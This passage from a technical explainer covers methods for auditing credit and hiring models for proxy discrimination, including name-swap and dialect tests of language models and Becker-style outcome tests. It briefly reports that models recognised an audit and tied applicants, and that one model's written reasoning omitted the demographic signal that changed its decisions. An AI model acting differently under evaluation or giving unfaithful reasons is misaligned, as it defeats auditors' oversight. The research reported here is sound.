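Three other tests detect different things, and they disagree about the lender's use of postcode among high earners.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Factory case | Savings case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient shift | The feature's weight changes when A joins the regression on repayment | pass | fail |
| Input accountability | The feature still differs between groups among people with the same repayment outcome | fail | fail |
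| Proxy use | Part of the model both tracks A and affects its output | fail | fail |
| Most revealing region | Some value of the feature almost identifies the group | pass | pass |

### The input accountability test

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues base their test in *Algorithmic Accountability* on *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case about a prison that required guards to meet a minimum height and weight. The prison argued that these were signs of strength. The Supreme Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement, but found that the prison had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job needed.

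The test reverses the usual regression by predicting the feature from the target, the quality that the employer or lender legitimately wants:

1. Regress the feature on the target: height ≈ a + b × strength.
2. Take the residual, the part of height that strength doesn't explain.
3. Check whether the residual is correlated with A. If it is, drop the feature.

Bartlett and colleagues tried this on 800 simulated prison employees. Strength did little to explain who met a height requirement of 5 feet 10 inches, and women were 35 percentage points less likely than men to meet it after adjusting for strength, so height failed the test. A muscle-mass measurement passed, with a gap of about 1 point that could easily be due to chance, even though fewer women than men were strong enough for the job. But with 2 million simulated employees, a gap of only 0.13 points was statistically significant, even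 though the measurement was designed to be unbiased.

The target limits which features a lender can defend. Courts have accepted creditworthiness as a reason for unequal results in lending, so Bartlett and colleagues expect a feature to fail the test if it identifies people unlikely to shop around for a cheaper loan, however profitable it is. An employer can pass the test by setting the wrong target. If guards need a strength of 60 but the prison requires 80, an exam that measures strength perfectly will pass even though it excludes qualified women.

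For a lender, the main difficulty is that repayment is a noisy measure of ability to repay. In the factory case, 72 of the 86 high earners in group 1 who would repay live in North, compared with 18 of the 74 in group 2. Postcode therefore fails the test, although it predicts repayment equally well in both groups. Income would fail for the same reason, as would almost any imperfect predictor whose distribution differs between the groups. Bartlett and colleagues recognise that default is a crude measure of creditworthiness and suggest repeating the test with alternatives, such as an estimate based on borrowers' cash flow. Without a better measure, a lender that followed the rule strictly would have few features left to use.

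The verdict on postcode still has some support, because the lender refuses 56 high earners in group 2 who would have repaid and only 14 such applicants in group 1. Whether this difference counts against the lender depends on what "equally qualified" means, as in the dispute over systemic discrimination.

Bartlett and colleagues suggest handling combined proxies by repeating the regression with various functions of the features in place of a single feature, but they don't work out the details. An auditor could test the model's whole score here too.

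### Proxy use inside a model

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use as the presence of an intermediate computation in the model that is associated with A and influences the output. To measure influence, the auditor replaces the result of that computation with the result for a randomly chosen person and records how often the decision changes.

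This definition covers combined proxies from the start. In the example with two schools, the step that combines postcode and school would be the proxy, even though neither input is associated with A. But searching every possible computation in a large model takes too long. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, made the search fast for models that only add up weighted inputs:

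prediction = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

A component P contains any fraction, from none to all, of each term. The auditor sets a minimum for each of two quantities, and a component that reaches both is a proxy:

association = (correlation between P and A)²

influence = variance of P / variance of the prediction

The test considers fractions of terms because 70% of one term plus all of another may be more closely associated with A than either term or their full sum. Yeom and colleagues solve an optimisation problem to find the most influential component whose association with A is above a given level. A faster, approximate version never misses a proxy but sometimes flags a component that isn't one, which the auditor can check by computing the component's association and influence.

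In one study, a model predicted violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 census and policing variables, none of which measured race directly. The single variable most closely associated with racial make-up had an association of 0.73. A component that combined 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked the variables one by one would have underestimated how closely the model could track race.

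Yeom and colleagues found much less proxy use in their approximation of the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, which scores people's risk of being involved in a shooting. No component whose association with race was above about 0.04 had much influence. They could not run the real model, but their approximation explained about 80% of the variation in its scores.

The definition doesn't depend on why the feature predicts the outcome, so it treats the factory and savings cases alike. The whole model also counts as one of its own components, so if the groups' average predictions differ at all, the model is a proxy when the auditor sets the association threshold low enough. Yeom and colleagues therefore let the auditor exempt one justified variable. A component is then excused if it stops being a proxy without that variable and isn't much more closely associated with A than the variable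 is. When they exempted gang membership in the Chicago model, no remaining proxy had an association above 0.033. But the auditor still has to judge whether gang membership is a fair input, just as they have to judge which controls L to choose.

Some of the components may also matter less than their influence suggests. In the crime model, one component that Yeom and colleagues treat as a proxy varied 14.5 times as much as the final prediction, because other terms cancelled out most of its variation.

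### A feature's most revealing region

An average measure of association can miss a rare value that strongly suggests someone's group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives an example from the Adult data. Judged by mutual information, "United States" as native country was more closely associated with the Asian-Pacific Islander group than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" was. Sharma instead proposes dividing each feature into regions, such as tenths of the income range or individual job titles. The auditor finds the region with the largest share of people from the protected group and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold:

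T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the strength of evidence required, meaning how many times more common the region must be among group members than among other people. Sharma uses B = 19 as an illustration.

| Group's share of applicants (π) | Threshold (T) with B = 19 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 3% | 37% |

A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for small groups, whereas the formula requires equally strong evidence for every group. For a group that makes up 3% of applicants, a region would have to be about 614 times as common among members as among other applicants to reach the threshold.

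In one simulation, 91% of people within a narrow band of a feature's values belonged to the group, but the feature's overall correlation with group membership was only 0.02. Small regions can also have a high share of group members by chance, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval for the share.

The auditor doesn't need repayment data or access to the model, so the test is easy to run on thousands of candidate features. But it measures only how well a feature reveals A, and the result depends heavily on B. In the savings case, 80% of high earners in South belong to group 2, which is below the 95% threshold, so postcode passes even though all its weight comes from A. It would fail if B were 4 or less.

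Sharma leaves the choice of B to each organisation and suggests using accepted features, such as credit scores, as reference points. Doing so would make current lending practice part of the standard. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. These ties don't make the formula wrong, but a regulator should be wary of letting a lender choose its own B.

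The test doesn't detect proxies formed by combining features, so postcode and school in the earlier example would both pass. Sharma acknowledges this and relies on separate testing for disparate impact to catch them. An auditor could also train a model to predict A from all the inputs together. Huang and Hooker point out that accurate predictions would show only that proxy discrimination is possible, not how much of it occurs in a given model.

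### Training with the attribute and averaging it out

Deleting a feature that fails the coefficient-shift test throws away its real information, and other features may borrow the same weight from A. The alternative associated with Pope and Sydnor is to use A in training but not in individual decisions:

1. Train the model on past borrowers, with A as an input.
2. For each new applicant, predict repayment once as a member of group 1 and once as a member of group 2.
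3. Average the two predictions, using the same weights for everyone, such as the groups' shares of the population.

In the phone example, the trained model predicts 0.90 − 0.02W for group 1 and 0.80 − 0.02W for group 2. Averaging them gives

score = 0.85 − 0.02W

The averaged model keeps the phone's own predictive weight and removes the weight it had gained by standing in for group membership. With a cutoff of 82%, the blind model would refuse all 1,000 phone users, 750 of them in group 2, because it gives them an 80.5% chance of repaying. The averaged model gives them 83% and approves them. This makes the lender's predictions less accurate, since phone users in group 2 actually repay 78% of the time. Pope and Sydnor say the method can remove proxy effects while keeping more of the model's accuracy than dropping the contested features would.

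The method also removes combined proxies if the model is flexible enough to learn how A relates to repayment. With A available in training, the two-school model would learn that postcode and school add no information about repayment beyond A, and it would predict 80% for everyone. Lindholm and colleagues developed a related approach for insurance in 2022, called discrimination-free pricing. Huang and Hooker cite it alongside Pope and Sydnor's work.

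Bartlett and colleagues object that the averaged model can remain badly biased. They simulated 500 White and 500 non-White students with the same distribution of aptitude. Aptitude alone determined how well the students did at college, but admission test scores depended equally on aptitude and family wealth, and the White students were much wealthier. The college wanted students whose predicted performance was above average.

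| Prediction based on | Non-White students qualifying | White students qualifying |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 13 | 465 |
| Test score and race | 250 | 248 |
| Test score, with race averaged out | 15 | 468 |

The model with race subtracts 4.72 from each White student's predicted performance to correct for the effect of wealth on the score. Averaging subtracts 2.36 from everyone, so White students keep the same advantage over non-White students. The example is extreme, because the racial gap in wealth is five times the spread within each group, but it shows that averaging A out corrects the weight on a feature without correcting for a feature that understates one group's ability.

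The method also requires the lender to know every past borrower's group, which most lenders outside the mortgage market don't. Prince and Schwarcz propose requiring firms to collect and disclose this data, and to use models that isolate the predictive power of acceptable variables. Applicants may reasonably distrust a lender that asks for their race, even if the purpose is to keep race out of its decisions, and the records would make deliberate discrimination easier. Sharma notes that it is legally unsettled whether lenders may use protected traits in model development, even when the finished model never receives them. A lender can avoid asking by guessing A from surnames and addresses, but errors in the guesses usually leave the allowed features with some of the weight they get from standing in for A.

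## Changing the attribute in the input and comparing decisions

An auditor who can query the lender's model can run a paired test. The auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the marker of the protected attribute A, and checks whether the decision changes. This doesn't require comparing different people.

For a model that reads a table of features, the marker to change is the A column. If changing it from group 1 to group 2 changes a decision, the model uses A directly. A model that doesn't receive A always passes, because there is nothing to change. The postcode model passes even in the savings case, and so does the model that worked out people's groups from postcode and school. Changing the A column also doesn't change anything A may have affected, such as the applicant's address. Changing those things too requires a causal model.

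Paired tests reveal more about language models, which read CVs, loan files and complaints as text instead of a fixed list of allowed features. A name, dialect, club or university in the text can signal A, and the auditor can change one of these and leave the rest alone.

### Counting the pairs with different decisions

Most pairs get the same decision twice, so the gap depends entirely on the others. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the group 1 version succeeds, and c the number in which only the group 2 version does. With n pairs, the gap is (b − c) / n. McNemar's test computes

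χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and the gap is significant at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of job applications each. The two applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively White or Black. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, advanced only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points (χ² ≈ 186). Each job advert appeared in four pairs, which are not independent, so the researchers resampled whole adverts to get a confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

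Pairing reduces the data an auditor needs. If 6% of pairs get different decisions, about 4,700 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point gap in approval rates. Comparing separate applicants, with approval rates near 50%, would take about 39,000 from each group.

McNemar's test can still miss a model that reacts to names. If 300 decisions change in each direction, the gap is zero even though 600 decisions changed. But some of those decisions might have changed anyway, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AgentFairBench* by repeating identical requests. Three Anthropic models returned the same score only 35% to 56% of the time, compared with 97% for a Llama model set to minimise randomness.

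A comparison with this noise has to use the same number of scores on both sides. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeats, got a ratio of about 2.4, and mistook it for substantial disparity.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured group gaps and unstable decisions separately. Two language models rewrote American consumer finance complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, then chose a remedy. On complaints held back for the final test, the rate of monetary remedies differed between groups by at most 0.5 percentage points. Yet two versions of the same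 complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. A customer can therefore lose a refund because of wording even when the groups' results are almost equal.

Rewriting can also change the facts by accident. Two other language models checked a sample of rewrites and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. Decisions were still unstable among the rewrites that neither model flagged.

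### What a name signals

A name can suggest class as well as race. It can also suggest age, because names go in and out of fashion, and *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds regional origin and when a family immigrated. Name lists that researchers commonly use have this problem. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, drew on a classic set of names and found that 11 of its 18 White names, but none of its Black names, were in the highest quarter for social status.

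Suppose the invented lender uses a language model to read loan files, and an auditor submits the same files under four kinds of name:

| | Higher-status name | Lower-status name |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 72% approved | 66% approved |
| Group 2 | 70% approved | 64% approved |

Comparing higher-status names from group 1 with lower-status names from group 2 gives a gap of 8 points. At equal status the gap is only 2 points, so most of the 8 points comes from the difference in status. To separate the effects of group and status, the auditor needs several names for each combination of the two, preferably with ratings of how people perceive each name.

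The 8-point gap may still matter. If applicants in group 2 have lower-status names more often, they lose loans because of how the model responds to those names. *What's in a Name?* (2024) treats name audits as evidence about disparate impact rather than disparate treatment, because the audits measure the effect of names, not of race.

The files also need to resemble those of real applicants. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) points out that a name-swap test shows discrimination only if its pairs correspond to groups of people whose treatment matters, and that ruling out discrimination would require pairs for all such groups. A model that treats names alike on excellent loan files may still treat them differently on borderline ones.

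### Name swaps on recent models

Audits of newer models mostly find small gaps, and the clearest gaps favour Black applicants. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested hiring, lending and medical triage, and *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested mortgage decisions.

| Audit | Models | Result of changing names |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, hiring | GPT-3.5-turbo and 13 later models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names; nine later models favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap |
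| Morla and colleagues, hiring, lending and triage | Three Anthropic models and a Llama model | White men's names scored lowest in four hiring comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, hiring, lending and triage | Two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three commercial ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5) | No significant gap in 36 planned comparisons |
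| Tripathy and Buckmann, mortgages | Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B | No significant gap |

For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment in which large American employers favoured White names by 1.6 points.

In the mortgage audit's 1,500 pairs, Gemma-3-12B approved only the applicant with the White name in 12 and only the applicant with the Black name in 10. With so few differing decisions, an audit of that size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.9 percentage points, so finding "no significant gap" rules out a large effect but not a very small one.

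Vohra and Ravikiran tested what their audit could detect by planting gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably tell a gap of 0.10 from zero. In one part of the study, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but only because those names happened to be on weaker applications. Comparing names on the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

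Language models can also recognise an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that differed only in the applicant's name, the models tied them every time and usually described the request as a fairness test. They also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence of a hidden racial preference. The researchers had to mix applications of different quality to get informative rankings.

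The surrounding text may affect decisions more than the names do. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no racial gap when models screened résumés using a short prompt that warned against discrimination. When they added Meta's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers pages, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points.

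Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result doesn't rule out similar gaps in newer models under realistic conditions. An auditor should test with the lender's actual prompt and the kind of files the lender receives.

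### Dialect, activities and schools

A model can pass a name-swap test and still react strongly to another signal. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed this in 12 versions of older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers gave the models texts in African American English and in standard American English, some of which were direct translations of each other. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Yet when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive stereotypes.

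In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested both names and dialect on 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing a White name with a Black one raised the share of "hireable" answers in every model, by 3 points on average. Rewriting a self-introduction in African American English lowered that share in every model, by 30 points on average. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that the models favoured Black applicants.

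The need for formal writing in some jobs could explain part of the fall in hireability, but 16 of the 19 models also rated the writers as less intelligent, even though the content was the same. The dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, so it covers a much narrower range of texts than the name test.

Hobbies and volunteering raise a similar question about relevance. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, activities and hobbies to 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore, creating 4,000 variants. Across 18 models, variants suggesting Chinese or Caucasian applicants generally ranked highest, and those suggesting Malay or Indian applicants lowest. Some markers may be relevant to the job, such as a robotics club, which can indicate technical interest. But when only the stated language differed, the Chinese version won most often in all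 four models tested. None of the adverts required a language, although an employer may value Mandarin without asking for it.

The form of the question can also create a gap. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine open-weight models to compare pairs of Australian résumés. When the models had to choose one, they selected minority applicants at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The models were mostly choosing whichever résumé came first, and the gap disappeared when ties were allowed. Auditors should therefore submit each pair in both orders and allow ties, or have the model judge each application separately, as a lender usually would.

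### Encoding an attribute and using it

A model may be able to identify an applicant's group without the group affecting its decision. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, the models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. But when the models scored the résumés one at a time, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

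Auditors can also examine an open-weight model's internal state, the numbers it computes between input and answer. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted Gemma's internal state for each White-name mortgage file from its state for the matching Black-name file, then averaged the differences. The size of this average grew from near 0 to about 1,200 through the model's layers, then fell to about 8 in the last one. The model therefore encoded something about race, or about something else associated with the names, even though it approved both groups at almost the same rate.

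They next added the average difference to Gemma's internal state for 32 approved White-name files. In the middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Adding differences between names of the same race had much less effect. This shows that the encoded information can change decisions, but not that it normally does. The smallest amount they added was five times the natural difference, whereas the original name swap produced only the natural difference and changed few decisions.

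Removing the information is better evidence of use. Karvonen and Marks located a direction in each model's internal state that separated Black from White names, and applied this formula at every layer:

v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

Here v is the internal state, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If applications with White names average 4 along u and those with Black names average 2, the formula moves every application to 3 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. They removed a similar direction for gender.

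Removing the information reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, in the four open-weight models tested, which came from the Gemma and Mistral families. Overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, so the models had not stopped making sensible decisions. The smaller gaps suggest that the models had been using the information.

With names removed, the models favoured applicants affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. Removing the directions learned from other data reduced this gap too. University can signal prestige as well as race, but the reduction makes race a more likely explanation. However, a direction learned from names may also carry information about class. If removal had changed nothing, that wouldn't have ruled out race, because the models could have been using it in a form that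 a single direction doesn't capture.

A model's stated reasons are a poor substitute for these tests. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal. The model's written reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender.

### Resetting suspected proxies

Auditors of tabular models can extend the paired test by changing suspected proxies as well as A. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) divides the inputs into "merit" features and "protected proxies". The auditor sets the proxies to values typical of the advantaged group, runs the model again and computes

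shift = original score − score after the reset

If the reset moves an applicant across the cutoff, the auditor flags that decision for human review. This takes only two queries per applicant and, unlike a group average, directs reviewers to particular cases.

In Barach's experiments on the Adult data, the "proxies" are the sex, race and over-40 columns themselves, so the experiments don't test features that merely correlate with those traits. Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's to men's approval rates from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to "merit" features, such as education and working hours, that correlate with the protected traits. The method scores 0.963 out of 1 at detecting biased decisions, but a decision counts as biased only if the method's own reset changes it.

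Barach reports an average shift of +7.49 points for men, which doesn't fit the description of the method. Resetting a man's sex to male changes nothing, and in Barach's worked example older age and minority race lower scores, so men's average shift should be zero or negative. The code may use a different baseline from the one described.

Even with the right baseline, the result can depend on how the auditor divides the features into merit and proxies. In the postcode model, no decision changes if the auditor counts postcode as merit. If the auditor counts it as a proxy, resetting everyone's address to North turns 100 refusals into approvals, 80 of them in group 2. The results are the same in the factory and savings cases, although postcode predicts repayment in its own right only in the factory case. The auditor therefore needs repayment data, for example from a coefficient-shift test, before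 deciding which features to reset.

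## Comparing how accepted people turn out

Once its loans have run their course, a lender can also be judged by who repaid. The economist Gary Becker argued that a biased decision-maker gives up something in order to discriminate. A lender that demands more of group 2 turns away people who would have been good customers, so the few it accepts should repay more often than its borrowers in group 1. Becker's outcome test therefore treats this result as a sign of discrimination against group 2:

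P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 2) > P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1)

The sign is reversed for police searches. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers seem to search that group on weaker evidence.

The test has no L, so the auditor can't leave out a relevant control or include an illegitimate one. Anything a loan officer learned in an interview but never wrote down still affects who got a loan and who repaid. If one group is less creditworthy on average, a fair lender would accept fewer people from it, but those it accepted could still repay at a different rate from everyone else, because a cutoff sets the lowest acceptable chance of repayment, not the average among those accepted. Becker wrongly assumed the rates would be equal, so he thought the test would work in this case too.

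### One cutoff, two repayment rates

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the lender approves everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger applicants | 500, of whom 95% would repay | 500, of whom 99% would repay |
| Weaker applicants | 500, of whom 50% would repay | 500, of whom 50% would repay |
| Approved | 500 | 500 |
| Repayment among borrowers | 95% | 99% |

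The lender applies the same 90% cutoff to both groups, yet the outcome test suggests that the lender demands more of group 2. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because nobody in either group is close to the cutoff, so the averages describe people well above it. The figures would be the same if the lender had used cutoffs of 60% for group 1 and 97% for group 2, or 94% for group 1 and 55% for group 2.

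The problem also arises with more than two kinds of applicant. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) draw two smooth, overlapping distributions of repayment chances and apply the same 50% cutoff to both. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time, and those in the other repay 64% of the time.

The outcome test can also indicate bias in the wrong direction. The lender that penalised discount shoppers approved group 2 less often than group 1 at both levels of risk. But 640 of its 740 borrowers in group 1 had high incomes, compared with 240 of its 420 borrowers in group 2. About 87% of group 1's borrowers would repay and 81% of group 2's, so the test would indicate that the lender favoured group 2.

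### Error rates have the same problem

Algorithm auditors often compare error rates instead, such as the share of people who would default but get a loan anyway. In the example with the 90% cutoff, 275 applicants in group 1 would default (25 stronger and 250 weaker), and the lender approves 25 of them, or 9%. In group 2, 255 would default and the lender approves 5, or 2%. The error rates differ even though the cutoff is the same, because group 2's stronger applicants are less likely to default.

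Error rates also depend on how many people are far below the cutoff. The lender refuses 250 of the 745 people in group 2 who would repay, or 34%. If group 2 instead had 200 stronger applicants and 800 weaker ones, the lender would refuse 400 of the 598 who would repay, or 67%, under the same rule.

A gap in error rates still shows which group bears more of the lender's mistakes, and that may be reason enough to look for better information about its applicants. But the gap is poor evidence of a double standard. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, notes that treating equally qualified people alike on average usually requires treating the groups differently at the cutoff.

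### Assuming that drivers respond to the police

In 2001, the economists Knowles, Persico and Todd defended the outcome test for police searches with a model of how drivers and officers respond to each other. Suppose officers think a search is worthwhile if the driver has at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband. If 30% of some recognisable kind of driver carried it, officers would search all of them, and carrying would stop being worth the risk. If only 10% did, officers would search none of them, and more would start carrying it. Behaviour settles only when, within every kind of driver that officers search, 20% carry contraband. The average success rate then equals the cutoff, and infra-marginality disappears.

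Critics doubt that anyone behaves this way. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) reports Engel and Tillyer's objection that the model requires every driver to be rational and to know exactly how likely a search is. The model suits lending even less, because borrowers have limited control over whether they can repay and no reason to let their chances of repaying fall to the lender's cutoff.

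In 2006, Anwar and Fang dropped the assumption about drivers and compared officers of different races. If officers are unprejudiced, the ranking of driver groups by search rate should be the same whatever the officer's race, and so should the ranking by success rate. The test can't detect a prejudice that all officers share, and it can't be used on a lender that applies a single model to everyone.

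### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues instead estimate the cutoffs directly. Their threshold test assumes that each search happens in three steps:

1. The officer judges the driver's chance of carrying contraband, p. The values of p for each race in each police department follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.
2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t, the department's cutoff for that race.
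3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

Each race in each department then has three unknowns: the average of its curve, the curve's spread and the cutoff. The data provide only two figures, the search rate and the success rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed figures. The researchers reduce the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the average and the spread each combine one number for the driver's race with one for the department.

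They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, because searches of them find contraband less often than searches of white drivers. But officers searched Asian drivers least often, and the estimated cutoff for them is close to the one for white drivers. In Raleigh, the two tests give different results for Black drivers. Officers searched them twice as often as white drivers (4% against 2%) and found contraband slightly more often (16% against 13%), so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test gives a lower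 cutoff for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%). Under its model, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often because more of them were easy for officers to recognise as likely to be carrying contraband.

That explanation comes from the assumed curves, because nobody observes p. Simoiu and colleagues use two invented situations to show how much the curves matter. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and the searches succeed 39% and 44% of the time, respectively. In the first situation, the cutoffs are 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, so red drivers are treated worse. In the second, the cutoffs are 30% and 25%, so blue drivers are treated worse. No amount of data on searches and finds could distinguish the two situations without further assumptions. Goel helped invent the threshold test, but he and Gaebler later described it as "sensitive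 to the exact model form".

The North Carolina findings are therefore more convincing for some departments than for others. In 57 of the 100 departments, Black drivers were searched more often and with less success, so the simpler tests agree with the estimated cutoffs. In 42, the search rates and success rates supported opposite conclusions, so the result depends on the assumed curves.

### Looking only at marginal cases

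An auditor could avoid infra-marginality by comparing only marginal people, those who just made the cutoff. Human decision-makers don't record who these people were, but the auditor can infer it from differences between decision-makers. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applications to a strict loan officer and a lenient one, and each officer reviews 1,000 applications from each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
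|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 500 approved, 460 repaid | 300 approved, 280 repaid |
| Lenient officer | 600 approved, 540 repaid | 400 approved, 370 repaid |
| Difference | 100 more approved, 80 more repaid | 100 more approved, 90 more repaid |

If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra borrowers are the marginal ones. Of these, 80% repay in group 1 and 90% in group 2, so the officers seem to require more of group 2. The lenient officer's overall repayment rates, 90% and 92.5%, differ much less. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used this idea in 2018 to study bail judges, who receive cases roughly at random.

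Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argue that even perfect knowledge of marginal outcomes may reveal nothing about bias. Suppose a loan officer rewards loyalty by requiring a 90% chance of repaying from new customers in either group, and one percentage point less for each year a customer has been with the bank. New customers have an 80% chance of repaying in group 1 and a 76% chance in group 2, and in both groups the chance is one point higher for each year with the bank. The marginal customer in group 1 has been with the bank for five years and has an 85% chance of repaying (90 − 5 = 80 + 5), while the marginal customer in group 2 has been there for seven years and has an 83% chance (90 − 7 = 76 + 7).

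The marginal test would indicate that the officer favours group 2, although the rule is the same for both groups, and even if loyalty is equally common in each. Canay and colleagues prove that such a test can also miss real bias or indicate bias against the wrong group. They show that it works if the cutoff doesn't vary with anything the researcher can't see, though it may differ between groups.

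Hull instead calls a decision-maker unbiased if the decisions could have come from ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome that is supposed to matter and applying one cutoff. The loyalty rule is biased by this definition because the officer is pursuing something other than repayment. An advantage of this definition is that the researcher doesn't have to specify what the decision-maker knew. Hull's example is a judge who overlooks some of what defendants say in interviews but makes accurate predictions from the rest. This judge passes the marginal test under Hull's definition, but under Canay and colleagues' definition the overlooked answers can make the test uninformative.

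Canay and colleagues object to a similar redefinition by Arnold and colleagues because it compares marginal people who differ in more than race, so a judge whose rule ignores race can count as racially biased. Both sides accept the same mathematics, so the choice depends on what the decision-maker is allowed to pursue. If a lender's only legitimate aim is repayment, Hull's test detects departures from that aim. If the lender may also value loyal customers for the profit they bring, the auditor should compare profits instead of repayment, or compare only people who have been customers for the same number of years.

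Even under Hull's definition, a pass doesn't mean that the lender ignored A. A lender that broke the ban by using group membership to make accurate predictions would still pass if it then applied one cutoff. Careless decisions can pass too. Hull describes Feigenberg and Miller's study of Texas traffic stops, where troopers seemed to choose whom to search almost at random but searched minority drivers more. The marginal test found no bias. Hull proposes also checking how marginal outcomes change as the decision-maker becomes more lenient. If a loan officer ranks applicants accurately, each further batch of approved applicants should repay less often than the one before.

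### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel's test needs only two figures for each group, the approval rate and the repayment rate among borrowers. It reports discrimination against group 2 when both of these hold:

P(D = 1 | A = 2) < P(D = 1 | A = 1)

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 2) > P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1)

In other words, group 2 gets fewer loans and repays them more often. If the two comparisons disagree, the test is inconclusive.

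Their theorem concerns a lender that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, r, from everything it knows, and approves applicants whose r is above t₁ in group 1 or t₂ in group 2. If both conditions hold, and the lender approves at least some of group 2, then t₂ is higher than t₁. The theorem requires the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that group 2's share among applicants with the same r must either keep falling or keep rising as r increases. This tends to hold when repayment is about equally hard to predict in both groups.

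The proof starts by supposing that the lender does not hold group 2 to a higher standard, so t₂ is no higher than t₁. There are two cases:

- **Group 2 is the more creditworthy group.** More of its applicants are above any given cutoff, and a lower cutoff would only add to them. Group 2 therefore can't have the lower approval rate.
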